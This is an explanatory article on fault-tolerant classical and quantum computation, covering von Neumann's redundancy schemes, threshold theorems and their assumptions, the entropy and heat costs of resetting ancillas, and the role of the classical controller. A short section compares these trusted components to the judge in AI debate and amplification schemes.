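# Components that fault-tolerance schemes must assume reliable, and their analogues in AI oversight

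## What does a fault-tolerance theorem promise, and what does it assume?

Fault-tolerant computing is the study of how to get dependable results from parts that sometimes fail. A fault is an event in which a component deviates from its prescribed rule. The field's central theorems show that if every part fails rarely enough, a designer can add redundant parts in the right arrangement and make the whole computation as reliable as they like, however long it runs. Each theorem also takes something for granted, such as a supply of clean bits, a clock, or the computer that directs the repairs. A trusted part is a component that a proof or protocol assumes, without checking, to work correctly or within a stated error bound. People who use AI systems to supervise more capable AI systems also have to decide which judgments to take on trust.

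### Von Neumann's circuit

John von Neumann (1952) posed the problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. A logic circuit is a network of gates, each of which reads one or more bits (0s or 1s) and outputs another. Von Neumann supposed that every gate gives the wrong output with the same small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else, and asked whether a circuit built from such gates could still compute what it should.

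Left alone, the errors do worse than spoil an answer here and there. Take a one-gate memory that should go on repeating a stored bit. If $\rho_s$ is the probability that the bit is still right after $s$ cycles, then

$$\rho_s - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)^s\,(\rho_0 - \tfrac12).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a bit that is certain to be right at the start has a 57% chance of being right after a hundred cycles, hardly better than a coin toss. Von Neumann thought the real difficulty was that the output eventually has nothing to do with the input.

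Running three copies of a computation and taking a majority vote protects against faults, but doing this at every stage roughly triples the number of gates for each further step. Von Neumann estimated that a computation 160 steps deep would need about $2\times10^{76}$ gates, more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit, and each gate with a row of gates working in parallel. In his numerical example, a bundle means "yes" when at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" when at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. When a row of gates combines two bundles, the fraction of wrong wires in the output can be as large as the sum of the fractions in the two inputs, so errors can build up from stage to stage. He therefore added a second stage after each working stage, called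 the restoring organ, which only pushes the bundle back toward agreement.

In its simplest form, the restoring organ splits every wire into three, shuffles the copies, and feeds them in threes to majority gates, one for each wire of the new bundle. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the wires is wrong and the shuffle has mixed them well, a majority gate receives two or three wrong inputs with probability $3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3$, which is far below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. The majority gates are themselves faulty, so the wrong fraction never reaches zero. In *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, the computer scientist Peter Gács (2023) gives the rule of thumb that a wrong fraction below $5\varepsilon$ comes out below $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a gate fails. For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5% and 2.5% of the wires arrive wrong. About 0.2%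 of the majority gates receive mostly wrong inputs, and the gates' own faults add another 0.5%, so about 0.7% of the wires leave wrong. The next working stage adds more errors, and the restoring organ after it can bring the wrong fraction back down.

Without the shuffle, each majority gate would get three copies of the same wire's signal and correct nothing. Von Neumann also worried about circuits with feedback, in which a gate's error can return to the same gate later, so that the machine in effect stores its errors and repeats them.

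The chance that a bundled operation goes wrong falls roughly exponentially with the number of wires in the bundle. For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann put that chance at about 3% with 1,000 wires and at a few in ten billion with 10,000. In a circuit of $N$ gates, each bundled operation needs a failure chance well under $1/N$, and a bundle whose thickness grows like $\log N$ achieves that. The construction therefore turns a circuit of size $N$ into one of size $O(N\log N)$, meaning at most some constant times $N\log N$. The constant was large. Von Neumann's example, a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run eight hours between errors, needed bundles of 14,000 wires, and he called the technique impractical for the hardware of 1952.

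Some functions need the extra logarithm. If a function has an input at which flipping any one of $s$ different bits would change the answer, a reliable circuit for it needs at least on the order of $s\log s$ gates. Two Russian mathematicians published a proof of this lower bound in 1977, but later readers found errors in it, and *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (Gács and Gál, 1994) gave a sound one. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that "almost all" functions, in a certain sense, need only a constant factor more gates.

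As Gács states the result, the new circuit is right with probability $1-O(\varepsilon)$. More redundancy cannot improve on that, because a single output bit has to come from some last gate, and that gate fails with probability $\varepsilon$ whatever came before it. Von Neumann avoided this limit by leaving the answer as a bundle of wires. But someone who wants a plain yes or no then has to count the wires, and the analysis assumes that the count is correct, which makes the person or device that reads the bundle a trusted part.

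### Syndromes, ancillas and the controller

Von Neumann called his own treatment of error unsatisfactory and thought the subject should have a thermodynamic theory. The terms used in quantum error correction are closer to what he wanted. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be 0, 1, or a superposition, which is a weighted combination of the two. Measuring a qubit destroys the superposition and leaves either 0 or 1. Noise can flip a qubit's value, as it can with an ordinary bit, or flip the sign between the two parts of the superposition, an error that ordinary bits cannot have.

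Entropy measures, in bits, how random a system's state is. A bit that is certainly 0 has no entropy, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Noise raises the entropy of a computer's memory, and error correction has to move that entropy out.

To correct an error without disturbing the data, a machine measures something other than the data. In the simplest case, which uses ordinary bits, it stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, then checks whether the first and second bits agree and whether the second and third agree. If one bit has flipped, the two results identify it without revealing whether the stored value was 0 or 1. Such a pattern of results is called a syndrome, and it shows where errors probably are. Quantum codes rely on syndromes because measuring the data directly would ruin it. Gottesman's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* works through the standard teaching example, which spreads one logical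 qubit over seven physical ones and can correct any error on any one of the seven.

An ancilla is an extra bit or qubit, prepared in a known state, that stores the answers as a record of the errors. The machine then discards or resets it. Gottesman compares the process to a refrigerator that pumps heat from the data into cool ancillas. It can limit how hot the data gets, but it can never make the data cooler than the ancillas.

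The controller is the ordinary computer that reads the syndromes, works out the corrections and directs the next operations. In the simplest models it makes no mistakes.

### The threshold

Suppose that each physical operation fails with probability $p$, and that a code can repair any single error in a block. The block fails only if two errors occur in it before the next round of correction. The probability that two given operations both fail is $p^2$. If there are $c$ pairs of operations whose joint failure would make the block fail, the encoded operation fails with probability of about $cp^2$. The number $c$ can be large, because correction itself adds many operations that can go wrong. The encoded operation is more reliable than a physical one only if $cp^2<p$, or equivalently $p<1/c$. The threshold is therefore $1/c$, the fault rate below which adding redundancy makes the whole computation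 more reliable.

To go further, a designer encodes again, treating each encoded qubit as if it were a physical one. This is concatenation. Write $p_k$ for the error after $k$ levels, so that $p_{k+1}=c\,p_k^2$. Multiplying both sides by $c$ gives $c\,p_{k+1}=(c\,p_k)^2$: each level squares the quantity $cp$. Hence

$$p_k=\frac{(cp)^{2^k}}{c}.$$

With $c=100$ and $p=0.001$, the product $cp$ is 0.1, and the errors shrink as follows. The last column counts data qubits for the seven-qubit code and leaves out the ancillas.

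| Levels of coding | Error per operation | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-3}$ | 1 |
| 1 | $10^{-4}$ | 7 |
| 2 | $10^{-6}$ | 49 |
| 3 | $10^{-10}$ | 343 |

The exponent on $cp$ doubles with each level, while the number of qubits grows only sevenfold. Three levels reach a useful error rate, since the most valuable algorithms need at most one error in $10^{10}$ operations, according to Riverlane's *Motivation for quantum error correction*, a textbook from a quantum computing company. Above the threshold, each added level increases the error. With $p=0.02$, one level gives an error of 0.04 and two levels give 0.16.

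The value $c=100$ is only for illustration. Preskill (1998), in *Reliable Quantum Computers*, made a deliberately crude count for one type of gate and got $c=684$, which gives a threshold near 0.15%. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek (1997), in *Resilient Quantum Computation*, counted 1,204 operations in their network and showed that at most a million pairs were harmful, which gives a threshold of one in a million. Proofs have since improved, and the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) put the best proven thresholds at around 0.1%, with numerical evidence that a few percent might be tolerable.

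*Quantum Refrigerator* (Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim, 2013) gives a careful statement of the threshold theorem. If the error rate is below a certain constant, then for any quantum circuit on $n$ qubits that runs for $t$ steps, and any target error $\delta$, there is a fault-tolerant version whose output distribution is within $\delta$ of the ideal one. The width and running time of this version each exceed the original's only by a factor polynomial in $\log(nt/\delta)$. The tolerable error rate does not depend on how long the computation runs, but the size of the machine does, so the theorem guarantees a big enough machine for any given length of computation but does not guarantee that one finite machine can run forever.

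### What the theorems take for granted

Preskill and Gottesman both list the assumptions behind quantum thresholds, and von Neumann and Gács state theirs for ordinary bits. Together, these make eight assumptions.

1. Faults are independent. If one qubit fails with probability $10^{-5}$, two given qubits fail together with probability $10^{-10}$. Weaker conditions will do: in Gács's account of grids of simple cells, a subject that he and Andrei Toom developed, it is enough that any particular set of $k$ faults has probability at most $\varepsilon^k$. What Ben Or and colleagues count as truly necessary is that the noise never makes many qubits fail at once in a correlated way.

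2. Faults are transient. A transient fault spoils a component's present state and leaves its rule intact, so the component works normally at the next step. Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, treats this as essential to the model. An earlier paper, Gacs (1989), *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, gave reasons to believe that many of the same techniques would work for permanent faults, but that was an expectation and not a theorem.

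3. Many operations happen at once. This one is necessary, since stored information decays everywhere all the time and repair has to keep up everywhere. Running two computers and comparing them now and then does not help, because both will have gone wrong between comparisons. A machine that does one thing at a time can be reliable only if, as Gacs notes, some part of it is exempt from faults.

4. Fresh ancillas keep arriving. Ben Or and colleagues found this to be necessary for long computations under noise that drives qubits toward complete randomness, but not under noise that drives them toward some more orderly state, which can itself do the cooling.

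5. The controller makes no errors. As an approximation this is a good one, given that modern classical components fail at a rate below $10^{-17}$, the figure in Chu (2026), *Quantum Error-Correction Codes, Stabilizer Formalism, and Fault-Tolerance*. It is also dispensable: the quantum machine can do the controller's work itself, redundantly, and Gottesman judged that this lowers the threshold only a little.

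6. The wiring and the rules stay fixed. Von Neumann let the gates fail but not the connections between them, nor the plan of the circuit. Designers can relax the demand that any two parts be able to interact, because thresholds survive when each qubit touches only its neighbours. The constructions described here all keep the rest of this assumption, and none of these authors proves that it is necessary.

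7. All parts keep time with a common clock. Von Neumann took every delay to be a whole multiple of one unit and admitted that real nervous systems might not oblige. Designers can drop this assumption, at least for some machines: Gács constructed a fault-tolerant line of cells that update at irregular moments.

8. The computation starts correctly. Gács relaxed this as well, for the case in which the machine has only a small amount to remember: every cell can begin in the same state, and the organisation needed for error correction emerges by itself. An unknown quantum input is another matter. Preskill points out that encoding it can never succeed with fidelity (closeness to the intended state) better than $1-O(\varepsilon)$, because a fault may strike before the protection is in place and no later measurement can reveal it. This is the counterpart, at the entrance, of the error at von Neumann's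 last gate.

The proofs also assume that the error rate $\varepsilon$ stays constant as the machine grows. Preskill's counterexample is a computer that holds all its qubits in a single ion trap, where they share the same vibrations and each added qubit can make the others less reliable. Von Neumann conceded that a constant $\varepsilon$ was unrealistic even for single gates, whose reliability may change over time or depend on their inputs.

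Relaxing an assumption usually weakens the guarantee. If the environment has a long memory and errors can build up in step with one another, a threshold still exists, but the provable value drops to roughly the square of the ordinary one, from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, for example. Gottesman believed that real noise would not be so well coordinated, but said no rigorous analysis supported this. He also knew of no device that met all four assumptions on his list (free interaction between qubits, fast and reliable classical processing, plenty of spare qubits, independent errors), and described the effect of relaxing several at once as poorly understood.

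### Overseeing AI systems

In AI oversight, competent checking is in short supply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise good performance in others without being able to do them, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In the hardest tasks, even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Time is also limited, and Irving and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict human verdicts would have to judge most cases.

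Recursive oversight is the practice of overseeing an AI system with the help of other AI systems, whose own oversight rests in turn on people or on earlier systems. One form is amplification, which Christiano and co-workers proposed in 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to copies of an AI assistant. Training then produces a new assistant that imitates the whole team, and the cycle starts again with the better assistant. (Reliability amplification, which combines several runs of a system that rarely fails into one that fails more rarely, is a separate idea.)

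Debate, the other main form, is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge declares a winner. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states a total for the whole range and a total for the lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number. With a little arithmetic and one primality test, the judge can then settle a question far too large to check directly. Whether this carries over to ordinary questions depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this claim as an empirical matter.

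The judge is the person or system that picks the winner. Irving and colleagues model it as a function that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), another formal study, also treats the judge as a fixed setting of the game rather than a player with its own moves. A more general term is oracle, meaning a source of answers that a protocol can query but not inspect. Human judgment is the usual example.

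## Why does error correction need a steady supply of clean bits?

A clean bit is one whose value is known, such as an ancilla that has just been set to 0. Error correction uses up clean bits because each round moves randomness from the data into the ancillas. The kind of noise determines whether fresh ones must keep arriving from outside.

### How one round of correction moves entropy

In the three-bit code, which stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, noise that flips each bit with probability 1% adds about 0.242 bits of entropy to the data. The machine records the code's two comparisons in two ancillas that start at 0, writing 1 for a disagreement. It then flips whichever data bit the pattern indicates.

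The data is now right unless two or three bits flipped at once, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The entropy still exists, but most of it is now in the ancillas. They read 00 in 97% of cases and each of the other three patterns in about 1%, which amounts to 0.240 bits. The remaining 0.002 bits stay in the data as errors the code cannot fix.

The next round needs ancillas that read 0. If the machine reuses ancillas without resetting them, it adds the new record to the old one. Suppose the last round left the pattern 10 and nothing has gone wrong since. The ancillas still read 10, so the machine flips a correct bit. After many such rounds, all four patterns are equally likely, whatever has happened to the data. The machine then flips a bit for no reason three times out of four, which moves entropy from the ancillas into the data.

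Preparing a large stock of ancillas in advance helps only for a while, because noise also affects idle bits. A waiting ancilla decays just as von Neumann's one-gate memory does.

The machine also cannot clean its ancillas using reversible operations alone. An operation is reversible if it never sends two different states to the same state. Such an operation can move entropy around but cannot change the total. Setting an unknown bit to 0 is irreversible, because 0 and 1 both become 0. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation versus Gaussian noise* (Ng and Preskill, 2008) therefore describes the ability to discard qubits and replace them with fresh ones as essential to the threshold theorem.

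### Computing with only the bits present at the start

*Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, 1996) determines how much a computer can do if it receives no fresh bits after it starts. In the paper's model, every gate is reversible, with as many outputs as inputs. In each time step, every wire flips with a fixed probability $p$ below one half, whether or not a gate is using it. All inputs, including any spare bits set to 0, are present at time 0.

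Reversibility and noise limit a circuit far more together than either does alone. Reversible circuits can compute whatever ordinary circuits can with only a constant factor more gates, and noisy circuits can do so with the kind of redundancy von Neumann described. Call a circuit worthless if, on every input, its output bit takes each value at least 49% of the time. Aharonov and co-workers proved that a noisy reversible circuit of depth $d$ (the number of time steps) is worthless unless its size is at least $2^{cd}$, where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the noise.

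The proof tracks the information in $n$ bits, $I=n-S$, where $S$ is their entropy. If every bit is known, $I=n$, and if all of them are random, $I=0$. Reversible gates leave $S$ unchanged, so only noise changes $I$.

The calculation is simplest for noise that, with probability $p$, replaces a bit with a random one. The replaced bits contain no information. The surviving bits are a random selection, on average a fraction $1-p$ of the whole, and $k$ bits picked at random from $n$ contain on average at most $k/n$ of the information. They may contain less, because some of it can lie in correlations. For example, two bits that always agree but are otherwise random contain one bit of information together and none separately. Uncertainty about which bits the noise replaced can only raise the entropy further. So if $I_t$ is the information after $t$ steps,

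$$I_{t+1}\le(1-p)\,I_t,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad I_t\le(1-p)^t\,n.$$

The right-hand side falls below one bit when

$$t>\frac{\ln n}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{\ln n}{p}.$$

With $p=0.01$ and a million bits, the machine's total information falls to one bit after $13.8/0.01005$, or about 1,375 steps. With a million million bits, it takes about 2,750 steps, so making the machine a million times larger only doubles that time. The definition of "worthless" is stricter than one bit across the whole machine. A bit that favours one value by 51 to 49 contains about 0.0003 bits of information. A machine that starts with a million bits has less than that in total after about 2,190 steps, so no output bit can then do better than 51 to 49.

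Flipping a bit with probability $p$ does more damage than replacing it with a random bit with probability $p$, because a random bit is right half the time. For flips, Aharonov and colleagues derived that the remaining information shrinks by a factor of $(1-2p)^2$ at each step. At $p = 0.01$, a million bits hold less than one bit of information after about 342 steps. As with random replacement, the time before the information is lost is proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of bits.

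They extended the theorem to quantum circuits, including ones whose gates act on all the qubits at once. Their proof for qubits had a flaw in the lemma about the average information in a randomly chosen subset. *Relative Entropy Convergence for Depolarizing Channels* (2015) gives a correct proof, so the bound of $1-p$ per step still holds. For qubits, that paper also cites a sharper factor of $(1-p)^2$, which cuts the 1,375 steps to about 690.

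Exponential size is sufficient as well as necessary. Aharonov and co-workers start with $3^d$ copies of each bit. After every step, the machine divides the copies into groups of three, takes a majority vote in each group, and keeps only the results. The votes keep the error rate below $p$ as long as $p$ is small enough, but each round leaves a third as many good copies, until only one remains. In effect, the machine starts with all its clean bits and uses them up at an exponential rate.

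It follows that noisy reversible circuits of polynomial size can compute the functions in the class NC¹ and no others. NC¹ contains the functions that ordinary circuits can compute with polynomially many gates and depth $O(\log n)$, where each gate reads a bounded number of bits. Adding two $n$-bit numbers is one example, since different parts of the sum can be computed at the same time. The noisy circuits cannot do tasks that need many more than $\log n$ sequential steps.

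Aharonov and co-workers list several small changes to the model that remove the limit, including noise that occurs only at gates, inputs that can arrive partway through the computation, and reversible gates with more outputs than inputs. Each change makes a clean bit available late in the computation. If noise occurs only at gates, for instance, a spare bit stays clean on an idle wire until it is used.

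### How many fresh bits each step requires

The 1996 theorem covers a machine that gets no fresh bits. In *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs*, Baumann, Stein and Linnhoff-Popien (2026) studied quantum reservoirs, which are fixed quantum systems that take in a stream of data and whose state is read out to make predictions. They asked how long such a system can remember something if it gets $k$ fresh qubits per step. The longest possible memory grows exponentially with $k$ and does not depend on the system's size, so keeping a bit for $T$ steps requires fresh qubits in proportion to $\log T$ at every step.

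Their example machine achieves this by majority voting. Suppose noise replaces each bit with a random one 10% of the time, so 5% of the bits flip per step. The machine keeps three copies of one bit. At each step it works out the majority, writes the result into three fresh bits, and discards the old copies along with the noise they have picked up. Two more fresh bits carry the instruction to keep or replace the stored value, making five per step. The machine loses the stored bit only when at least two of the three copies flip in the same step, which has a 0.7% probability per step. A trace of the bit stays detectable for more than 300 steps with five fresh bits per step, and for more than two million with fifteen. Without the voting, the copies last at most 53 steps.

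To prove that so many fresh bits are necessary, Baumann and colleagues track a quantity related to entropy that measures how many pure qubits' worth of order the machine contains. A simple count of entropy cannot prove this, because a machine with one known bit and a million random ones is almost completely random yet stores a bit perfectly. Each step of noise multiplies the amount of order by a factor below one, and the fresh qubits add to it. At the noise level in the example, it settles at no more than about 8.5 pure qubits' worth for each fresh qubit supplied per step, however large the machine is. Storing a bit in $m$ redundant copies takes about $m$ pure qubits' worth, so the supply of fresh qubits limits the redundancy, which limits how long the bit can survive.

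Fresh qubits also have to be used in the right way. In simulations of an ordinary eight-qubit reservoir, raising the supply from one fresh qubit per step to four cut the memory from 18 steps to 8, because each replacement also erased whatever the old qubit had stored. A reliable classical computer that reads syndromes and feeds corrections back can lift the limit, which assumes that no such computer is present and that the environment has no memory.

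### Noise that does the cleaning

The 1996 argument depends on noise that drives every bit toward complete randomness. In 2013, Ben-Or and colleagues studied other kinds of noise when no fresh qubits arrive from outside. They assumed perfect gates, the same noise on every qubit after each step, and no classical computer to read out syndromes.

The possible states of a single qubit form a ball, known as the Bloch sphere. States with no entropy lie on the surface, and the completely random state is at the centre. Noise moves states around inside the ball. Where a qubit ends up after the noise acts on it repeatedly is what matters, and there are three possibilities.

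| Typical noise | Where an idle qubit ends up | Effect on entropy | How long $n$ qubits can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depolarizing | At the centre, completely random | Rises until it reaches the maximum | About $\log n$ steps |
| Dephasing | On a line through the centre, with its 0 or 1 intact but no superposition | Never falls | A polynomial number of steps |
| Amplitude damping | At a point away from the centre, such as 0 | Can fall | An exponential number of steps |

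For depolarizing noise the logarithmic limit carries over from 1996.

Dephasing noise changes only the sign between the two parts of a superposition, so a qubit set to 0 stays at 0. The machine can therefore store clean ancillas until it needs them. Suppose it has $n$ qubits and runs a computation on about $n^a$ of them for $n^b$ steps. Correction uses at most about $n^a$ ancillas per step, so the stock lasts about $n^{1-a}$ steps, and the computation finishes in time if $a+b<1$. For example, with a trillion qubits, a computation on a million of them can run for a little under a million steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

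Under dephasing noise, no circuit can preserve even one unknown qubit for more than $O(n^3)$ steps. The total entropy never falls and cannot exceed $n$ bits, so in a run of $T$ steps it must rise by at most $n/T$ in at least one step. With dephasing, a rise that small is possible only if the qubits had almost no superposition left, which means the quantum information was already lost. The proof needs the rise to be of order $1/n^2$, which gives $T$ of order $n^3$. Simple storage lasts about $n/\log n$ steps, and Ben-Or and co-workers left open the gap between this and the upper limit. They also thought pure dephasing physically improbable, though dephasing is often the largest source of error.

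Amplitude damping is the noise caused by a qubit losing energy, as an excited atom does when it emits light and drops to its lowest state. If 1 is the excited state and 0 the lowest, an idle qubit drifts toward 0. The same noise that damages the data therefore also cleans an ancilla, returning it to 0 if it sits idle for long enough.

The quantum refrigerator uses this drift. One part of the machine runs an ordinary fault-tolerant computation, designed as if fresh ancillas were always available. Used ancillas go to a second part, a storehouse, where they sit untouched for $T$ steps while the noise brings them close to its resting state. That state need not be clean, and may be, for example, 0 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 40%. A third part, the refrigerator proper, takes the stored qubits in groups of $R$ and concentrates their entropy into $R-1$ of them, which leaves one qubit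 close to 0. The clean qubit goes to the computation and the others return to the storehouse. This does not violate the second law of thermodynamics, because the noise lowers the entropy of the waste qubits while they are in the storehouse.

The group size $R$ is constant for a given kind of noise, and the resting time $T$ grows only with the logarithm of the size and length of the computation. Noise also affects the refrigerator, so it must be weak enough that the refrigerator still produces qubits clean enough for the threshold theorem. The scheme works at any finite temperature, but noise from a very hot environment leaves idle qubits almost random, so the refrigerator then needs very large groups.

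Even this machine cannot run forever. With amplitude damping, each step has a probability of at least $p^n$ that all $n$ qubits relax to 0 at once and wipe out the computation. Ben-Or and co-workers conjectured that exponential time is the limit for every noise of this third kind. Fawzi, Müller-Hermes and Shayeghi (2022) proved it in *A lower bound on the space overhead of fault-tolerant quantum computation*. They showed that storing an unknown qubit for $T$ steps takes a number of physical qubits at least proportional to $\log T$, even if the machine receives fresh ancillas and uses an error-free classical computer. A finite quantum machine therefore cannot last forever, even with a perfect supply of clean qubits.

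### Resets made from noise

Ben-Or and co-workers knew how to lay out their refrigerator in two dimensions, with each qubit interacting only with its neighbours, but they doubted that it would work on a line. As the error rate falls, idle qubits take longer to relax, so the storehouses grow and push the parts of the computation further apart. In *Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise*, Shtanko and Sharma (2024) found a version that works in any number of dimensions, including one. Nonunital noise, such as amplitude damping, would make a completely random qubit less random.

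Their method produces a reset, an operation that sets a chosen qubit to 0, from ordinary gates and noise.

First, the machine scrambles a set of used ancillas with random gates. This destroys correlations left over from earlier rounds, which could otherwise cause many errors at once. The machine then lets the noise act until each ancilla is slightly more likely to be 0 than 1.

The next step is compression, in which a small circuit takes three ancillas and puts their majority value into one of them. If each ancilla is wrong with probability $\alpha$, the majority is wrong with probability $3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3$, as in von Neumann's restoring organ. The machine sorts the results into threes and repeats. If the ancillas start out wrong 45% of the time, and we ignore faults in the compression itself, the error falls as follows.

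| Rounds | Ancillas used | Chance that the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 9 | 39% |
| 4 | 81 | 26% |
| 6 | 729 | 8% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.09% |

Progress is slow at first and very fast at the end, so the number of ancillas needed depends mostly on how dirty they are to begin with. The scheme is wasteful because it uses 6,561 ancillas to extract one nearly clean bit, although by the measure $n-S$, about 140 ancillas of this quality already contain one full bit of information.

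Last, the machine swaps the cleaned ancilla with the qubit that it wants to reset.

The number of ancillas per reset depends on the noise but not on the length of the computation, so the total overhead grows only with powers of logarithms. The limit on tolerable noise is more serious. Shtanko and Sharma proved that the scheme works if the noise strength is below a bound that scales roughly as $\eta^{2.7/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, where $\eta$ is the distance of the noise's resting state from the centre of the Bloch sphere (1 for a perfectly clean state, 0 for a random one). If $\eta$ falls by a factor of ten, the bound falls about 500-fold on a line and about 23-fold on a flat grid. Qubits on a line have to swap past many others to reach one another, picking up errors on the way. Shtanko and Sharma describe their threshold as quite low, even with favourable noise, and leave open whether a better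 design could raise it.

Present machines usually clean an ancilla more directly, by measuring it and flipping it if it reads 1. *Measurement-Free Ancilla Recycling via Blind Reset* (2026), a study of superconducting and trapped-ion processors, explains that this often limits the speed of the whole machine because the measurement takes time, the classical electronics take more time to respond, and the process may disturb neighbouring qubits.

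*Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports an experiment on sixteen trapped ions that used no measurements mid-computation. The experimenters used fresh ions as long as they had them, which is the stockpile strategy that suits dephasing noise. They needed a reset only for one ancilla, in their run of Grover's search algorithm. They shone a laser on the ions to shorten the lifetime of an excited state, so the ancilla quickly left that state, and then used more light to put it into 0. This deliberately sped up relaxation, targeting the ancilla and not the data. The reset took 1.7 milliseconds, less than their version of a measurement, because the ion emitted only a few photons and the chain did not need recooling. The experiment shows that a machine can correct errors without measuring, but the resets came from a laser the experimenters controlled,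 so it did not test whether a machine's own background noise can supply them.

### Where the entropy goes

A reset moves entropy out of the computer and into something else, which the proofs usually leave out. Ng and Preskill made this assumption explicit and called it the "two-reservoir" hypothesis. One reservoir, the bath, interacts with the qubits and causes the noise. The other, the sink, absorbs heat each time the machine erases a qubit. The two never interact, and the sink has infinite heat capacity, so it never warms up however many qubits the machine erases.

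Ng and Preskill left open what happens if the sink and the bath are connected, or if there is no separate sink. Without a separate sink, the bath would have to absorb the entropy as well as cause the noise. A computation of unlimited size would then need a bath with unlimited heat capacity and some process that keeps returning the bath to equilibrium. The quantum refrigerator has no separate sink, and its proof assumes that the noise stays the same from the first step to the last, which amounts to assuming that the bath never warms up. The refrigerator therefore needs no clean qubits from outside, but it still needs a place outside to put entropy.

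By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of entropy at temperature $T$ releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. For error correction, the entropy that matters is that of the syndrome record, as *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026) sets out. In the three-bit example, the two ancillas together contain 0.24 bits of entropy, so the minimum heat for erasing both is about an eighth of that for two random bits. Real resets release more than the minimum. *Reinforcement Learning Control of Information Erasure in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) gives a heat of $3.87\,k_BT$ for one method of resetting a random bit, compared with Landauer's minimum of $0.69\,k_BT$.

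Ishida and Hasegawa (2026), in *Thermodynamic Recycling of Algorithmic Failure Branches*, erased information on a real quantum computer while releasing less heat than Landauer's bound, the usual minimum. Some quantum algorithms succeed only part of the time, and the states left by failed runs are normally discarded. Ishida and Hasegawa used those states as the environment for the erasure, before the states had time to relax. This does not contradict Landauer's bound, which in its standard form assumes an environment in thermal equilibrium. The leftover states were not in equilibrium, and the erasure used the order that running the algorithm had already created in them.

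Heat from error correction can cause more errors. Bilokur, Gopalakrishnan and Majidy (2024), in *Thermodynamic limitations on fault-tolerant quantum computing*, modelled a layer of qubits on a slab of silicon with a refrigerator underneath. Erasing ancillas warms the top of the slab. Warmer qubits make more errors, so the machine has to correct more often, which produces more heat. Below a certain rate of cooling, the temperature climbs until the error rate passes the threshold and correction fails. Above that rate, the temperature settles and computation can continue. The boundary is sharp, so fault tolerance needs a minimum rate of cooling as well as a maximum rate of error.

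They then put in numbers for a 20-million-qubit superconducting machine factoring a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in RSA encryption. The temperature settled with current refrigerator performance, but without cooling the computation failed within seconds.

The first of these results looks fairly safe. At the machines' starting temperature, 10 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, erasing 20 million random bits a million times a second releases at least about 2 trillionths of a watt. The model's refrigerator can remove about 4 millionths of a watt at that temperature, roughly two million times as much. The figure of seconds is less certain because it depends on how often the machine corrects errors as it warms. Bilokur and colleagues chose the simplest rule for this because nobody knew the right one. At one round per microsecond, a typical pace for superconducting hardware, the minimum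 heat set by Landauer's limit would take many hours to warm the same slab to the point of failure.

In most machines today, this heat appears in the ordinary electronics that store and erase the syndromes, far from the qubits. Bilokur and co-workers expect that machines with millions of qubits will have to store and erase syndromes on the chip, and their model applies to that case. In machines that use trapped ions or atoms, photons carry the entropy away and mostly escape, though larger designs may include optical cavities that make the hardware more likely to reabsorb them.

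Real cooling and control equipment draws far more power than Landauer's minimum. In *The Threshold Theorem in Watts*, the philosopher Amit Hagar (2026) argues that the original threshold theorem ignored the resources needed to remove entropy and to do other work such as recalibrating the hardware. Hagar cites a working paper from the research organisation RAND that extrapolates from existing refrigerators to about 6 watts per qubit, or 125 megawatts for a machine that could break one 2,048-bit RSA key. Other estimates in the same survey range from megawatts for a well-optimised design to gigawatts for a poor one.

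By the threshold theorem, redundancy grows slowly as the target error rate falls. Hagar proposes comparing successive generations of hardware to measure whether power use also grows slowly, but does not claim that fault tolerance will fail. A machine may stay cool enough to work and still need more and more power for each further tenfold cut in its error rate. No published dataset yet combines the power use, error rates and decoding times of one machine at several code sizes.

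## Does the controlling computer have to be free of error?

A quantum computer can correct its errors without an error-free classical computer to direct it. But designers mostly keep the classical computer, because doing without it requires extra time and qubits.

### What the controller does in one cycle

In each correction cycle, the controller runs a program called a decoder, which works out which errors most likely produced the syndrome. The controller usually does not have to correct these errors immediately. It can record that a certain qubit has flipped and allow for this when it interprets later measurements.

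For some gates, the record is not enough. Clifford gates, the easiest to perform on encoded data, cannot run every quantum algorithm by themselves, so designers usually add one more, often the T gate. To perform a T gate, the machine prepares an extra qubit in a "magic" state, lets it interact with the data, and then measures the extra qubit. The result determines whether the data needs one further operation. Because the raw result may contain errors, the computation has to wait while the controller decodes it.

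Proofs commonly assume that the controlling computer makes no errors, is fast enough never to delay the quantum computer, and can reach every qubit to collect syndromes and send instructions.

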